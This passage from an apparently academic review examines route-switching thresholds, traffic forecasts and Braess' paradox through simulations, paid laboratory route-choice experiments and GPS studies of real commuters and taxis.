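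Di (2014), in *Boundedly Rational User Equilibrium*, also finds that bounded rationality may worsen the paradox. To compare a network with and without a new road, a planner has to choose among many equilibria, each with its own total travel time. *The Boundedly Rational User Equilibrium* (2018) deals with this by searching for the equilibria with the lowest and highest total travel times, and also treats the threshold as uncertain.

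Di's work began with the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis, which had about 140,000 daily users when it collapsed in 2007. Its replacement attracted only about 100,000 daily trips a year later. A switching threshold could explain the drop. Commuters who had found other routes would return only if the new bridge saved them enough time, so a temporary closure could change traffic permanently. Di acknowledges that the drop may have many other causes.

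### Eighteen drivers who can change their minds

Klügl and Bazzan (2004), in *Route Decision Behaviour in a Commuting Scenario*, tested a threshold together with a forecast. They simulated 18 drivers who chose between a main road and a side road for 200 rounds, a set-up that they took from laboratory experiments by Selten and colleagues. In that set-up the roads take

$$t_M = 6 + 2n_M \quad \text{and} \quad t_S = 12 + 3n_S$$

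when $n_M$ and $n_S$ drivers use them, and a driver's reward is 40 minus her travel time. With 12 drivers on the main road and 6 on the side road, both take 30, so everyone earns 10. A driver who left the main road would need 33, and one who left the side road would need 32. This is therefore a pure user optimum. It is also very close to the split with the highest average reward, so a low reward in this model means that traffic is far from equilibrium.

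Each driver chooses the main road with a probability that she adjusts according to the rewards she has earned on each road. Without a forecast, the drivers' average probability settled at about 0.68, close to the two thirds that equilibrium requires. Klügl and Bazzan varied the length of the drivers' memory from 10 to 500 rounds and found no significant difference in these probabilities.

With a forecast, a round has more steps:

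1. Each driver picks a road and announces it.
2. A traffic centre uses all the announcements to calculate a forecast.
3. Each driver sees the forecast and may change her mind. Some drivers always ignore it.
4. Everyone drives, learns the result and adjusts her probability.

The forecast would be right if nobody reacted to it. Drivers also have a tolerance for forecasts that are less than ideal, which acts as a switching threshold. The table gives the average number of drivers on the main and side roads, followed by the mean reward:

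| Drivers who ignore the forecast | Tolerance 1 | Tolerance 3 | Tolerance 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 and 8.8; 7.40 | 11.5 and 6.5; 8.92 | 12.3 and 5.6; 9.23 |
| 25% | 10.4 and 7.5; 8.78 | 11.5 and 6.5; 9.29 | 12.3 and 5.6; 9.29 |
| 50% | 11.3 and 6.6; 9.25 | 11.8 and 6.1; 9.71 | 11.9 and 6.0; 9.83 |
| 75% | 11.8 and 6.1; 9.77 | 12.0 and 5.9; 9.61 | 12.1 and 5.8; 9.27 |
| All | 12.3 and 5.7; 9.58 | – | – |

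When every driver reacted to the forecast and had a tolerance of only 1, they lost nearly all the benefit of what they had learned about the roads and did about as badly as if they had chosen at random. Random choice would put nine of the 18 drivers on each road on average and give a mean reward of 7.25.

Raising the tolerance to 5 brought the average split close to equilibrium and the reward to 9.23. Having half the drivers ignore the forecast, with the tolerance still at 1, raised the reward to 9.25. Both changes reduce the number of drivers who respond to the same forecast. Klügl and Bazzan conclude that traffic doesn't reach equilibrium when a large share of drivers react to the forecast, but that some tolerance makes it more stable.

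The forecast raised rewards only slightly. Drivers earned 9.58 when they all ignored it and 9.83 under the best combination in the table. Even that gain may be chance, because at a tolerance of 5 the reward falls from 9.83 to 9.27, for no obvious reason, when the share who ignore the forecast rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

The tolerance probably doesn't apply to the difference between the two forecast times. Moving one driver changes that difference by 5, so it can only be 0, 5, 10 and so on. Tolerances of 1 and 3 would then have identical effects, but their effects clearly differ. Drivers may instead compare the forecast for their own road with the time they expect on it. This threshold would differ from the one in boundedly rational equilibrium, because a driver could be content with her road even when the other was much faster.

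### The threshold and the informed share

Mahmassani and Jayakrishnan (1991), in *System performance and user response under real-time information*, had already simulated a commuting corridor in which some drivers had in-vehicle navigation. They varied both the size of this group and its switching threshold, which set how readily its members changed route. Jayakrishnan and Mahmassani (1992), in *In-Vehicle Information Systems for Network Traffic Control*, reported that equipping less than 30 per cent of drivers may bring almost all the benefit, and that equipping more could make traffic worse on some networks.

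Their successor model has the most detailed results. Jayakrishnan, Cohen and colleagues (1993), in *A Simulation-based Framework for the Analysis of Traffic Networks*, simulated about 31,000 vehicles on a network of city streets and one motorway. An informed driver reconsiders at every junction and switches if

$$T_{\text{current}} - T_{\text{best}} > \max(\eta\, T_{\text{current}},\ \tau),$$

where both times cover the rest of the trip under present traffic conditions. The fraction $\eta$ varies among drivers by up to a quarter either side of its mean, and $\tau$ is one minute. With $\eta = 0.2$ and 10 minutes to go, a driver wants to save more than 2 minutes. With 3 minutes to go, the one-minute minimum applies. Uninformed drivers take the best route at departure and keep it.

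Jayakrishnan and colleagues tested six mean values of $\eta$ with informed shares from 0 to 100 per cent:

| Mean threshold (share of remaining trip) | Effect of informing more drivers |
|---|---|
| None or 10% | Average trips shorten quickly up to an informed share of about 25%, but lengthen again as it approaches 100% |
| 20% | Trips shorten quickly up to about 25%, then slightly more |
| 30% or 40% | Similar to 20% |
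| 50% | Trips can take longer than with no information at all |

A threshold of 10 per cent gave the largest improvement, about 7.5 per cent. With a threshold of 20 per cent, the average trip fell from 13.5 minutes without information to 12.9 when a quarter of drivers were informed and 12.7 when all were. The 10 per cent threshold worked better when few drivers were informed, but the 20 per cent threshold avoided the losses that occurred when all were informed.

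Drivers who were very reluctant to switch routes did badly for a different reason. Early in their trips, they left poor routes for streets that were still quiet. When those streets became congested, the drivers wouldn't leave them for a modest time saving. A threshold high enough to prevent overreaction can also prevent drivers from correcting their mistakes.

These differences are only a few per cent, and Jayakrishnan and colleagues warn that random fluctuations were large on such a small network. They call the results illustrative. The simulation also covers only one peak period, so it measures how thresholds affect drivers' reactions during a trip, not whether commuters converge over many days.

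Other simulations from the same period support the main pattern. *Impact of ATIS on Drivers' Decisions and Route Choice* (Abdel-Aty, Vaughn and colleagues, 1993) summarises 123 runs by Mahmassani and Chen. Traffic information could severely worsen traffic when drivers switched routes for any gain, but was more likely to help when they switched only for gains above a threshold. The results suggested that information providers might need to coordinate their advice once as few as 10 or 20 per cent of drivers received it.

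Yet informing a large share of drivers isn't harmful in itself. *Route choice and advanced traveler information systems* (1996) proves that on a simple network of parallel roads, giving accurate information to more drivers cannot make traffic worse. The drivers in Jayakrishnan and colleagues' study see current conditions, which may change before they reach those roads. A threshold can reduce the harm from such information, but a forecast that accounts for how drivers will respond to it would remove the cause of the harm.

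### How small the Braess threshold is

In the Cologne simulations, a driver stays on her previous route if the sum of the differences between her estimates for all the routes is below 10 sweeps. With three routes this is a stricter condition than it looks. Call the estimated times $a \le b \le c$. The sum is

$$(b-a) + (c-b) + (c-a) = 2(c-a),$$

or twice the range. A threshold of 10 therefore means that the fastest and slowest routes must be within 5 sweeps of each other. In the four-link network there is only one difference to count, so the limit is 10. Opening road 5 halves the effective threshold.

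Both limits are tiny compared with the thresholds in other simulations:

| Simulation | Threshold as a share of an equilibrium trip |
|---|---|
| Jayakrishnan and colleagues | 0–50% of the remaining trip |
| Ye and Yang | 0–23% |
| Klügl and Bazzan | 3–17%, if the tolerance is in units of travel time |
| Bittihn and Schadschneider, four-link | 0.5–1.4% |
| Bittihn and Schadschneider, five-link | 0.2–0.8% |

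In state 3, with 248 cars and a short road 5, the 5-sweep limit is about 0.5 per cent of the travel time, or 12 seconds on a 40-minute commute.

The threshold still creates a narrow band of resting points on the two old routes. With 248 cars in the four-link network, the band runs from a 121–127 split to a 127–121 split.

In the five-link network, the rule also counts routes that the driver isn't considering. At the pure equilibrium in state 3, nobody uses route 23. Road 3 is nearly full, so route 23 would take roughly 1,100 to 1,200 sweeps, compared with 978 on the other two routes. The sum of the differences is therefore at least about 240, even if routes 14 and 153 are equal, so the threshold never applies and a driver on route 14 will switch to route 153 to save a single sweep.

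So the threshold can't explain why most drivers with memory keep their routes in state 3. A more likely reason is that their estimates change slowly. A driver who remembers one route as 20 sweeps faster needs many trips to change her mind, and until then she behaves as if she had a strong habit. Drivers who follow the forecast don't have slow-changing estimates, and in this state they have no working threshold either. The two groups might differ less if both had a realistic threshold.

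The threshold can matter in states 2 and 4, where equilibrium traffic uses all three routes. In state 2 the effective limit of 5 sweeps is about a quarter of the 21 sweeps that road 5 saves. But on a short road that is a quarter full, three more cars raise the forecast by 5 sweeps, so even small fluctuations take followers outside the band.

The two articles that followed Bittihn's thesis report no other threshold. A useful test would be to change the rule so that a driver compares only her own route with the fastest one, and then try thresholds of 0, 1, 5 and 10 per cent of a trip.

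Even a 10 per cent threshold might not be enough in state 3. That is about 98 sweeps, and four more cars on the nearly full road 3 could add more than that to the travel time. The delay in counting the drivers on road 1 can send far more than four drivers the same way.

In state 2 a threshold of that size would probably steady traffic, but it could leave the new road underused and the old routes still slower. While road 5 is empty, the new route is about 120 sweeps faster than the old ones. Drivers would start to use it, but no more would switch once the difference fell to 67 sweeps, or 10 per cent of a trip.

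## Laboratory experiments with human drivers

In a laboratory experiment, people choose the routes, usually for money, and a formula turns their choices into travel times. The researcher knows where the user equilibrium is, as in a simulation, but does not have to choose rules for how drivers use their information and change routes.

### When players see only their own travel times

In *Commuters route choice behaviour*, Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007) ran the 18-player game that Klügl and Bazzan simulated. The players, mostly law and economics students in Bonn, chose between a main road and a side road 200 times in about an hour and a half. They earned more on shorter trips. At equilibrium, 6 players take the side road and everyone earns 10 units a round. The players didn't know the travel-time formulas, only that the main road is faster when both roads carry the same number of cars.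 In six of the 12 sessions, they saw only the travel time on the road they had taken, and in the other six they saw the times on both roads.

In the sessions where players saw only their own travel times, an average of 5.98 players took the side road, so the average times on the two roads were almost identical. But the number on the side road kept changing until the end, with a standard deviation of 1.78. Selten and colleagues conclude that the players did not converge to equilibrium, even though 200 rounds should have been enough to show a tendency toward it.

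These fluctuations are no larger than chance would produce. In the game's symmetric mixed equilibrium, each player takes the main road with probability 58/85, or about 0.68, and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{18 \times 0.68 \times 0.32} \approx 1.98.$$

Still, only about 4.8 players changed roads each round, compared with 7.8 in the mixed equilibrium, where each player draws a road at random. Selten and colleagues reject the mixed equilibrium for this reason, and because it predicts too few players on the side road. They prefer to describe the results as fluctuations around the pure equilibrium. But people who choose independently and have different favourite roads would also change roads less often and produce smaller fluctuations than in the mixed equilibrium, so the results could have arisen without much coordination.

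The fluctuations increased the average travel time. With $n$ players on the side road, the group's total travel time is $756 - 66n + 5n^2$. If $n$ varies with standard deviation $\sigma$, the squared term adds $5\sigma^2$ to the average total, which is 0.88 units per player when $\sigma$ is 1.78. *Experiments and Simulations on Day-to-Day Route Choice-Behaviour* (Selten, Schreckenberg and colleagues, 2002), an earlier version of the study, reports average earnings of 9.11 per round, so the fluctuations account for nearly all of the shortfall from 10.

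### Direct and contrary responses to a bad trip

After a slow trip, a driver may switch roads because she expects the same road to be crowded again tomorrow. Selten and colleagues call this a direct response. In a contrary response, she stays because she expects everyone else to switch. A contrary driver may also leave a road after a good trip because she expects it to attract a crowd.

To measure the tendency, they counted how often each player changed roads ($c$) or stayed ($s$) after earning less than 10 (marked $-$) or more than 10 (marked $+$), and calculated

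$$Q = \frac{c_- s_+ - c_+ s_-}{c_- s_+ + c_+ s_-}.$$

$Q$ ranges from $-1$, for a player who changes roads only after good trips, to 1, for one who changes only after bad trips. A player who changes after 30 of 50 bad trips and 10 of 50 good ones has a $Q$ of 0.71. Selten and colleagues classified 44 per cent of players as direct ($Q$ above 0.5) and 14 per cent as contrary ($Q$ below $-0.5$). The other 42 per cent had no strong tendency either way.

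These need not be fixed personality types. Selten and colleagues simulated 18 identical players who could take the main road, take the side road, respond directly or respond contrarily. The players repeated strategies that had given them high payoffs, and by chance they came to favour different ones. The simulation reproduced the average number of road changes and the spread of $Q$.

In every session, players who changed roads more often earned less. *Experimental analysis of day-to-day route choice dynamics in a three-link network* (Meneguzzer, 2012) reports a link between switching and average travel time among 30 people who chose between three routes for 50 rounds. They also saw only their own travel times, and they reached user equilibrium occasionally but didn't stay there. *Day-to-day traffic dynamics* (Meneguzzer and Olivieri, 2013) reports the same link in a second experiment with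 limited feedback. Trends in the data from that experiment suggest that traffic might have approached equilibrium with more rounds, but the 200-round experiment in Bonn makes that less likely.

Frequent switching may not cause slow trips, since drivers who happen to have slow trips also have more reason to switch. The direction of the response seems to matter too. In a two-route experiment, Meneguzzer (2019, *Contrarians do better*) found that direct responses, such as leaving a road after a slow trip, were more common, but that people who responded contrarily, such as by staying, had shorter trips on average. This makes sense if direct responders leave a slow road together, because those who stay then face less traffic. The advantage lasts only while contrarians are a minority, since a slow road would remain slow if everyone stayed on it.

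Meneguzzer's participants had full information about past travel times in one phase and partial information in the other. They reached equilibrium several times but never stayed there. The number of past trips they considered was related to their travel times only under partial information. This is some evidence that drivers' memory matters less when they can see what happened on every route.

### Past times on every route

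Seeing the times on both roads made Selten and colleagues' players slightly steadier. The standard deviation fell from 1.78 to 1.67, the number of road changes per round fell from 4.8 to 4.3, and average earnings rose from 9.11 to 9.24. Switching also declined over time in all six sessions that showed both times, but it had no consistent trend in the sessions where players saw only their own times. Selten and colleagues suggest that these players sometimes took the other road just to find out how long it took.

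On a larger network, by contrast, players earned less when they saw everyone's results. In *Degrading network capacity may improve performance* (Gisches and Rapoport, 2012), groups of 18 chose between four separate routes for 60 rounds. At equilibrium the routes carry 3, 3, 6 and 6 players, and everyone earns 100 units. Players in five groups saw the number of players and the payoffs on every route, while those in the other five saw them only for their own route. The average number of players on each route was close to equilibrium in both conditions, but players who saw only their own route earned 93.5 units and those who saw every route earned 91.0.

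On these four routes the equilibrium also has the lowest possible total cost. Since the averages were so close to it, nearly all the lost earnings must come from fluctuations. The mixed equilibrium provides a common scale for the two games, since its random choices also cost players money:

| Experiment | What players saw | Loss from the pure equilibrium, as a share of the loss in the mixed equilibrium |
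|---|---|---|
| Selten and colleagues, two routes | Own road | 74% |
| Selten and colleagues, two routes | Both roads | 63% |
| Gisches and Rapoport, four routes | Own route | 49% |
| Gisches and Rapoport, four routes | All routes | 68% |

The difference may have arisen because Gisches and Rapoport explained the cost formulas to their players, who therefore had less need to explore. When the players saw everyone's results, they may have all noticed the same underused route and moved to it together. The evidence that public information did harm is weaker than it looks from the earnings, because there were only five groups in each condition and the strongest statistical tests treat players in the same group as independent. Selten and colleagues used the safer method of comparing whole sessions, but found only a small benefit.

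Informing only some players about past congestion may work better than informing all or none. In *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, Noussair and Qiao (2026) found that informing everyone made traffic less efficient at first, but in the long run, informing some or all of the players was better than informing nobody.

Noussair and Qiao's groups had six players. The payoff tables in their *Online Appendices to Congestion Information and Efficiency* (2025) imply that each player adds 1 to the cost of one route or 2 to the cost of the other. At equilibrium, four players take the first route and two take the second, and each has a cost of 4. The value of a trip varied at random, so an uninformed player couldn't work out exactly how crowded her route had been.

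Noussair and Qiao also simulated these groups with a standard learning model. At the sensitivity that suited each condition best, the average cost over 40 rounds was 4.59 with nobody informed, 4.09 with half informed and 4.12 with everyone informed. A player who was the only one with information could save more than 1.5 per round. If two others had it, she could save at most 0.02, and if three or more had it, she saved nothing. Informed players move towards the route that would have been better in the previous round, which helps only if few do so. These savings come from the model, not from the players' results.

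### Braess' paradox with paid players

Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009), in *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*, tested whether players in a Braess network would learn from experience to avoid a harmful new road. With experience, the players instead converged on the equilibrium routes, even though their earnings fell sharply.

Gisches and Rapoport describe the simpler of the two networks used in that study. Each old route combines a short road, which costs each driver 10 times the number of drivers on it, with a long road that always costs 210. Without the new road, 18 players split evenly and pay 300 each. The new road is free and joins the two short roads. At equilibrium everyone uses it and pays $180 + 180 = 360$. Players chose a route 40 times with the new road and 40 times without it, and the order made no difference. The fluctuations shrank very slowly.

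In this network, a short road costs at most 180, even with all 18 players on it, so it is always cheaper than the long road it replaces. The new route is therefore best whatever the other players do, and the network doesn't test whether people can divide themselves between routes. The Cologne drivers faced a similar choice in state 1, where the same route was best for everyone, although there the new road shortened trips.

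The larger network of Gisches and Rapoport is a harder test. Adding two free roads to its four routes creates two more routes, which carry 6 and 12 players at equilibrium. The equilibrium cost of a trip rises from 190 to 240. Players were paid 290 minus this cost, so their equilibrium earnings fall from 100 to 50. They played first with the new roads and then without them.

Over the last ten of 60 rounds, the two new routes carried an average of 5.3 and 10.5 players with public information, and 5.0 and 9.9 with private information. Players in both conditions were close to the harmful equilibrium, as were both the forecast followers and the drivers with memory in the Cologne simulation of state 3. Players with private information earned 11 per cent more over the 60 rounds because they approached this equilibrium more slowly, so higher earnings are not a sign of equilibrium here.

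### Choosing again at each junction

Mak, Gisches and Rapoport (2014), in *Route vs. Segment*, tested whether information during the trip helps. Ten groups of 18 players travelled 50 times through a network of 12 roads and eight overlapping routes. In five groups, players chose a whole route at the start of each trip. In the other five, players chose one road at a time and saw at each junction how many players had reached each point. After every round, all players saw the past costs on every route.

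At equilibrium, six of the eight routes are in use and each trip costs 100. More than 3.3 billion assignments of the 18 players to routes produce this equilibrium, and the players couldn't communicate. Yet the average number of players on each route approached equilibrium quickly in both conditions.

In Mak and colleagues' experiment, players who chose at each junction used the extra information, but it hardly affected average traffic. They changed routes between rounds 24.4 times on average, compared with 28.5 times for players who chose at the start. Total costs were about 11 per cent above equilibrium when players chose at each junction and 13 per cent when they chose at the start. All the players moved through the network in step, so the information at each junction was never out of date. A second choice on the way helped much more in Lassarre and colleagues' queueing simulation, where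 queues could change after a driver had chosen.

About 40 per cent of players were still changing routes at the end. To explain how average traffic could settle anyway, Mak and colleagues fitted a model in which a player compares her last trip with what it would have cost on each other route. The attraction of another route $j$ is

$$A_j = \begin{cases} (\lambda + \lambda_+)(C_{\text{own}} - C_j) & \text{if it would have been cheaper,} \\ \lambda\,(C_{\text{own}} - C_j) & \text{if it would have been dearer,} \end{cases}$$

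and the attraction of her own route is a constant, $\lambda_0$. She then chooses by a logit rule. The parameter $\lambda_+$ represents regret at having missed a cheaper route, and $\lambda_0$ represents inertia. Both were clearly present.

Inertia in this model works like a soft switching threshold. A player is equally likely to stay or to move to a particular cheaper route when that route would have saved her $\lambda_0/(\lambda + \lambda_+)$. Early on, the differences in cost are large and players respond to them. Once the costs are nearly equal, inertia dominates and more players stay on their routes. The estimated inertia was stronger among players who chose at each junction, and it grew during the session in both conditions. The Cologne drivers' threshold, by contrast, is fixed.

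### One choice a day for 26 days

Most experiments compress months of commuting into an hour or two. Ye, Xiao and Yang (2018), in *Exploration of day-to-day route choice models by a virtual experiment*, collected one choice a day for 26 days from a much larger group, 268 people, mostly students in China. Every morning they received the previous day's travel times on three routes through the messaging app WeChat, and they had until nine in the evening to choose a route. At equilibrium each route carries about 89 people and takes 142 minutes.

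The fluctuations in route shares and travel times shrank during the experiment. By day 26 traffic was close to equilibrium, which is unlikely to happen by chance in this network. If everyone chose a route at random, the number of drivers on each route would typically differ from equilibrium by about eight. Eight extra drivers on one of the narrower roads would add nearly 40 minutes to the travel time.

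However, Ye and colleagues ended the experiment because traffic was close to equilibrium, so they could not find out whether it would have stayed there. The payment rule also differed from ordinary commuting, because only people on the fastest route won money, however small their advantage.

This rule may explain how the participants responded to differences in travel time. Ye and colleagues found that switching increased with the difference, but less than proportionally, so small differences had a relatively strong effect. A switching threshold would make their effect relatively weak. They also fitted five models of day-to-day adjustment, including Smith's. Each model helped to predict the next day's switching from the current day's traffic, but none could reproduce the whole pattern of fluctuations when started from the first day.

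### Which experiments offered a forecast

In the experiments so far, players received information only about past trips or, at Mak and colleagues' junctions, current traffic. *Route choice in the presence of a toll road* (Knorr, Chmura and Schreckenberg, 2014) comes closest to a forecast that depends on the players' own choices. Groups of 18 players chose between a main road, which cost each user $3n$ cents when $n$ players took it, and a toll road, which cost each user $30 + n$ cents when $n$ players took it. At equilibrium, 12 players take the main road and everyone pays 36 cents.

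Knorr and colleagues ran three versions of 50 rounds each, with six groups per version. In all three, players could see how many people had used each road in earlier rounds. In the second version, they first announced a choice, then saw how many players intended to take each road, and could change their minds. In the third, they had to pay 6 cents to see the intentions and revise their choice.

| | Past numbers only | Everyone sees the intentions | Players pay to see the intentions |
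|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the number on the main road | 2.17 | 1.75 | 1.44 |
| Players who revised their choice, per round | – | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| Average cost on the main road, without fees | 34.7 | 34.9 | 34.7 |
| Average cost on the toll road, without fees | 37.6 | 37.2 | 37.0 |

The intentions amount to a forecast that is right if nobody reacts to it. Klügl and Bazzan's simulated drivers did about as badly as random choice when they all reacted readily to such a forecast. The human players did better than random choice, which would give a standard deviation of 2.0 in this game. They may have reacted less often than the simulated drivers, or some may have expected the others to react.

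Traffic was steadiest when players had to pay. Only 2.4 of the 18 paid in an average round, and they could assume that the numbers would hardly change unless they moved themselves. The players' first choices followed the same distribution in both versions with announcements, so the improvement came from the revisions. Knorr and colleagues conclude that extra information helps when few people have it but brings no significant benefit when everyone gets the same information. Their results are slightly more favourable to informing everyone than this suggests, since traffic then fluctuated less than when players had only past numbers.

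The players paid more for the steadier traffic than it saved them. Over the session, they spent about 39 cents each on fees and saved about 12 cents each in travel costs, compared with players who saw only past numbers. As in Noussair and Qiao's simulations, they shared the benefit of better-informed choices unequally, because only the buyers paid for it.

Other researchers gave people numerical predictions in experiments where their choices did not affect traffic. In *The impact of travel information's accuracy on route-choice*, Ben-Elia, Di Pace and colleagues (2012) showed 36 unpaid volunteers an estimated time for each of three routes and a recommended route. A random number generator set the actual times. The recommended route was the fastest on 18 of 20 trips at high accuracy, 11 at medium and 6 at low. As accuracy fell, people moved mainly from a short but unpredictable route to a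 longer, reliable one. Recommendations influenced their choices most, followed by estimated times and then their experience of earlier trips.

Imants, Theeuwes and colleagues (2021) gave 24 experienced drivers in a driving simulator expected travel times on a road sign, advice from a navigation device, or both (*Effect of multiple traffic information sources on route choice*). Most drivers preferred the sign and followed it even when the device disagreed. When the sign showed equal times for both routes, the device's advice influenced their choice. Recommendations could therefore divide drivers between routes in the right proportions when a consistent forecast shows equal times.

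Neither experiment can show overreaction, because one person's choice did not affect anyone else's trip. They show that people follow forecasts and advice, which is necessary for overreaction but not sufficient. A test of the Cologne results would need players whose choices affect each other's travel times and a forecast that changes as they choose. None of these experiments had both, and none tested a forecast that accounts for how players respond to it.

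Shared information can also make trips longer without any instability. *Pre-trip information and route-choice decisions with stochastic travel conditions* (2014) tested a theoretical prediction that telling everyone the condition of two congested routes can raise travel costs, and found that costs did rise.

### Human and simulated drivers compared

By the three standards of convergence, people resemble neither of the two Cologne populations exactly. The table compares them with the simulated drivers in state 3 of the five-link network:

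| Drivers | Are average times or costs equal? | Are route shares steady? | Have drivers stopped switching? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selten and colleagues, own times | Yes | Yes, apart from chance | No, 27% switch each round |
| Selten and colleagues, times on both roads | Yes | Yes, apart from chance | No, 24% switch each round |
| Mak and colleagues, both conditions | Nearly | Close to equilibrium on average | No, about 40% at the end |
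| Knorr and colleagues, past numbers only | No, the toll road costs 8% more | Roughly, apart from chance | Not reported |
| Ye and colleagues | Nearly, by day 26 | Increasingly | Not reported |
| Cologne drivers with memory | Almost exactly | Yes, apart from small fluctuations | Mostly |
| Cologne forecast followers | Close but unequal | No | No, about half switch each round |

Comparing raw switching rates is misleading because the games have different numbers of routes. If players chose routes independently and at random each round, with the equilibrium proportions as probabilities, about 43 per cent would switch each round in Selten and colleagues' game and 73 per cent in Mak and colleagues' network. Actual switching was a little over half of these rates in both games, at least by the end. The Cologne forecast followers switched about as often as they would have by tossing a coin, and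 the drivers with memory switched far less.

People with private information therefore seem to switch routes much more often than the simulated Cologne drivers with private memories. This may be partly because a player can respond to her latest trip, whereas a simulated driver averages over 30 rounds. Differences between people may also matter. When some respond directly and others contrarily, many of their switches cancel out, so traffic can stay fairly steady while individuals keep switching. The Cologne drivers all follow the same rule, and none tries to guess what the others will do.

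### From paid games to commuters

These experiments are useful because the formulas are fixed, the number of drivers never changes, accidents don't happen, and the researcher can calculate the equilibrium exactly. Payment also gives players a reason to choose carefully. Knorr and colleagues learned from the operator of a German toll road that far fewer drivers used the road than its surveys had suggested.

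But the formulas also remove delay, one of the main suspected causes of instability. Every driver's choice affects the travel times immediately, and the times appear as soon as the round ends. In the Cologne five-link network, dozens of drivers may choose the same route before the first of them affects the forecast. Most of these games have no such delay, so steady traffic in the laboratory is weak evidence that traffic would stay steady with a live forecast on a real road.

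Small groups make overreaction hard to detect because random variation in route shares can hide a modest tendency to respond together. With 18 players, chance alone typically moves the share on Selten and colleagues' main road by 11 percentage points. In a group the size of Ye and colleagues', it moves each route's share by only about 3 points.

Habit probably has less influence in a laboratory game than on a commute. Selten and colleagues' players made a choice about every 27 seconds, and changing roads took no more effort than staying. To switch, a commuter has to learn a new route and may have to leave home earlier, so she has more reason to keep her usual one. She also has only one trip a day to learn from, and her memory of a trip three weeks ago is less exact than a payoff on a screen.

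These differences suggest that laboratory players switch routes more often than commuters do. The effect of information on their behaviour may carry over to real commuting better than their rate of switching. *The effect of travel time information on day-to-day route choice behaviour*, by van Essen, Thomas and colleagues, describes an experiment on real roads in which travel information made people less likely to switch, as it did in Selten and colleagues' two-road game.

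## Evidence from real roads and navigation apps

On a real road network, nobody knows the travel-time formulas or the equilibrium. Researchers have to reconstruct which route a commuter took, how long the other routes would have taken, and what the commuter knew when choosing.

### How often drivers take the fastest route

For *Do People Use the Shortest Path?* (2015), Zhu and Levinson put GPS devices in the cars of commuters in Minneapolis and St Paul for up to 13 weeks in 2008. The participants drove to work alone, and the reopening of the I-35W bridge that September was likely to affect their commutes. The devices produced usable records for 143 of the 190 participants, covering 25,157 trips, of which 6,059 were between home and work.

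The travel times came from the same cars. Zhu and Levinson divided the study into three phases, separated by changes to the road network, and each day into morning peak, midday and afternoon peak. For each of the nine combinations of phase and period, they averaged the speeds on every road with more than ten observations and gave other roads the average for their class. They then searched a network of 22,477 road links for the fastest path between the start and end of each trip, and used the same average speeds to time the route the driver had taken.

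Only 34 per cent of all trips followed the fastest path exactly, and that figure includes many short trips with no real alternative. Among commuting trips, the share was 13.5 per cent, or 21.7 per cent if up to a tenth of the route could differ from the fastest path. Tang, Levinson and Cheng also use GPS data from the same region to challenge the shortest-path assumption.

The lost time was often small. About half of all trips took less than 30 seconds longer than the fastest path, and almost 90 per cent took less than five minutes longer. But the average commute in the region was only 24 minutes, and about 70 per cent of commuting trips were at least 5 per cent slower than the fastest path. About 30 per cent were at least 20 per cent slower. Knowingly or not, real commuters tolerate much larger losses than the switching threshold in the Cologne simulations, which is at most 1.4 per cent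 of a trip.

Some of these losses may not be real. The average speeds cover several hours and many days, so a driver who avoided a jam on a particular morning could appear to have chosen badly. Zhu and Levinson also couldn't detect stops of less than five minutes, such as dropping off a child. A search for the fastest path through thousands of roads also tends to pick roads whose speeds are overestimated, which makes that path look faster than it is.

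### Individual routes and total traffic

The time drivers lose by not taking the fastest route is a better measure of how far traffic is from user equilibrium than the share of drivers who take that route. The share can be low even when traffic is close to equilibrium. If drivers split evenly between two equally fast routes and a researcher measures one as a second faster, half of them will be counted as missing the fastest route. Measured by lost time, the Minneapolis commuters were not at a strict equilibrium.

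Even so, the total traffic on each road might be close to its equilibrium value. Yildirimoglu and Kahraman (2018), in *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium*, tested this with about 190,000 taxi trips with passengers, all made on one weekday in Shenzhen, China. They estimated travel times from the taxis' GPS records and sent each trip along the best path by three different rules. If traffic is at user equilibrium, sending everyone along the fastest path in the observed traffic should roughly reproduce that traffic. For the morning peak, they found:

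| Rule for choosing paths | Trips that match the real route to within 10% | Variation in traffic between junctions that the rule explains | Typical error (vehicles per junction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest on empty roads | 37.6% | 75% | 74 |
| Fastest in the observed traffic (user equilibrium) | 38.2% | 89% | 43 |
| Least added delay for everyone (system optimum) | 26.3% | 60% | 83 |

The equilibrium rule was no better than the empty-road rule at predicting individual routes, but it was clearly better at predicting how much traffic passed through each junction. Drivers' deviations from the fastest path seem to largely cancel out.

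Every rule starts with the correct origins and destinations, so even one that ignores congestion explains 75 per cent, which makes the 89 per cent less impressive. Taxi drivers may also know the city better than commuters do. One day of data can show that traffic resembles an equilibrium, but not whether drivers reached it through day-to-day learning or whether it would last.

### Misjudged times and habit

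Drivers may take slower routes because they misjudge travel times. Zhu and Levinson cite earlier evidence that people systematically misjudge them, and one of their own tests fits that explanation. In the three weeks before the bridge reopened, 95 participants made 657 trips from home to work on 163 clearly different routes. The fastest path matched only 16 per cent of those routes, even when a match allowed a fifth of the roads to differ. Zhu and Levinson then added random errors to the time on each road and searched again for the fastest path. With errors as large as the measured variation in travel times, 48 searches found 33 per cent of the routes. With larger errors, 48 searches found 44 per cent, and 192 searches found 63 per cent.

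Commuters behave somewhat as if they took the fastest route according to faulty estimates of travel time. But the random errors could equally reflect preferences that researchers didn't measure, such as a dislike of traffic lights. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask drivers how long they think each route takes and compare the answers with the same drivers' GPS records.

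Habit is another possible reason. The 95 commuters used an average of 1.7 clearly different routes in about seven trips each, so many of them did vary their route, though not necessarily in response to travel times. A driver with a strong habit may never look at a forecast. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Analysis of the Conflict between Car Commuter's Route Choice Habitual Behavior* (Liu, 2022), people with a strong route habit checked traffic information before 15 per cent of their trips, compared with about 55 per cent for everyone else. The 15 per cent is a very rough estimate because it comes from only six checks in about 40 trips. It may also be that people form habits because they seldom check, rather than seldom checking because they have habits.

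If the pattern holds on real roads, it affects the informed share, because a commuter who has an app but doesn't open it on a familiar trip behaves like an uninformed driver. *The potential impact of Google Maps on mode choices* (Peer, Tomori and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 survey in Vienna in which almost 80 per cent of respondents said they regularly used Google Maps. That figure is an upper limit on the share who consult it before driving to work, and the true share could be far lower.

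### Routing apps in theory and simulation

Cabannes (2022) argues in a Berkeley doctoral thesis, *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic*, that navigation apps push traffic towards user equilibrium. The thesis's models and traffic measurements support this claim to different degrees.

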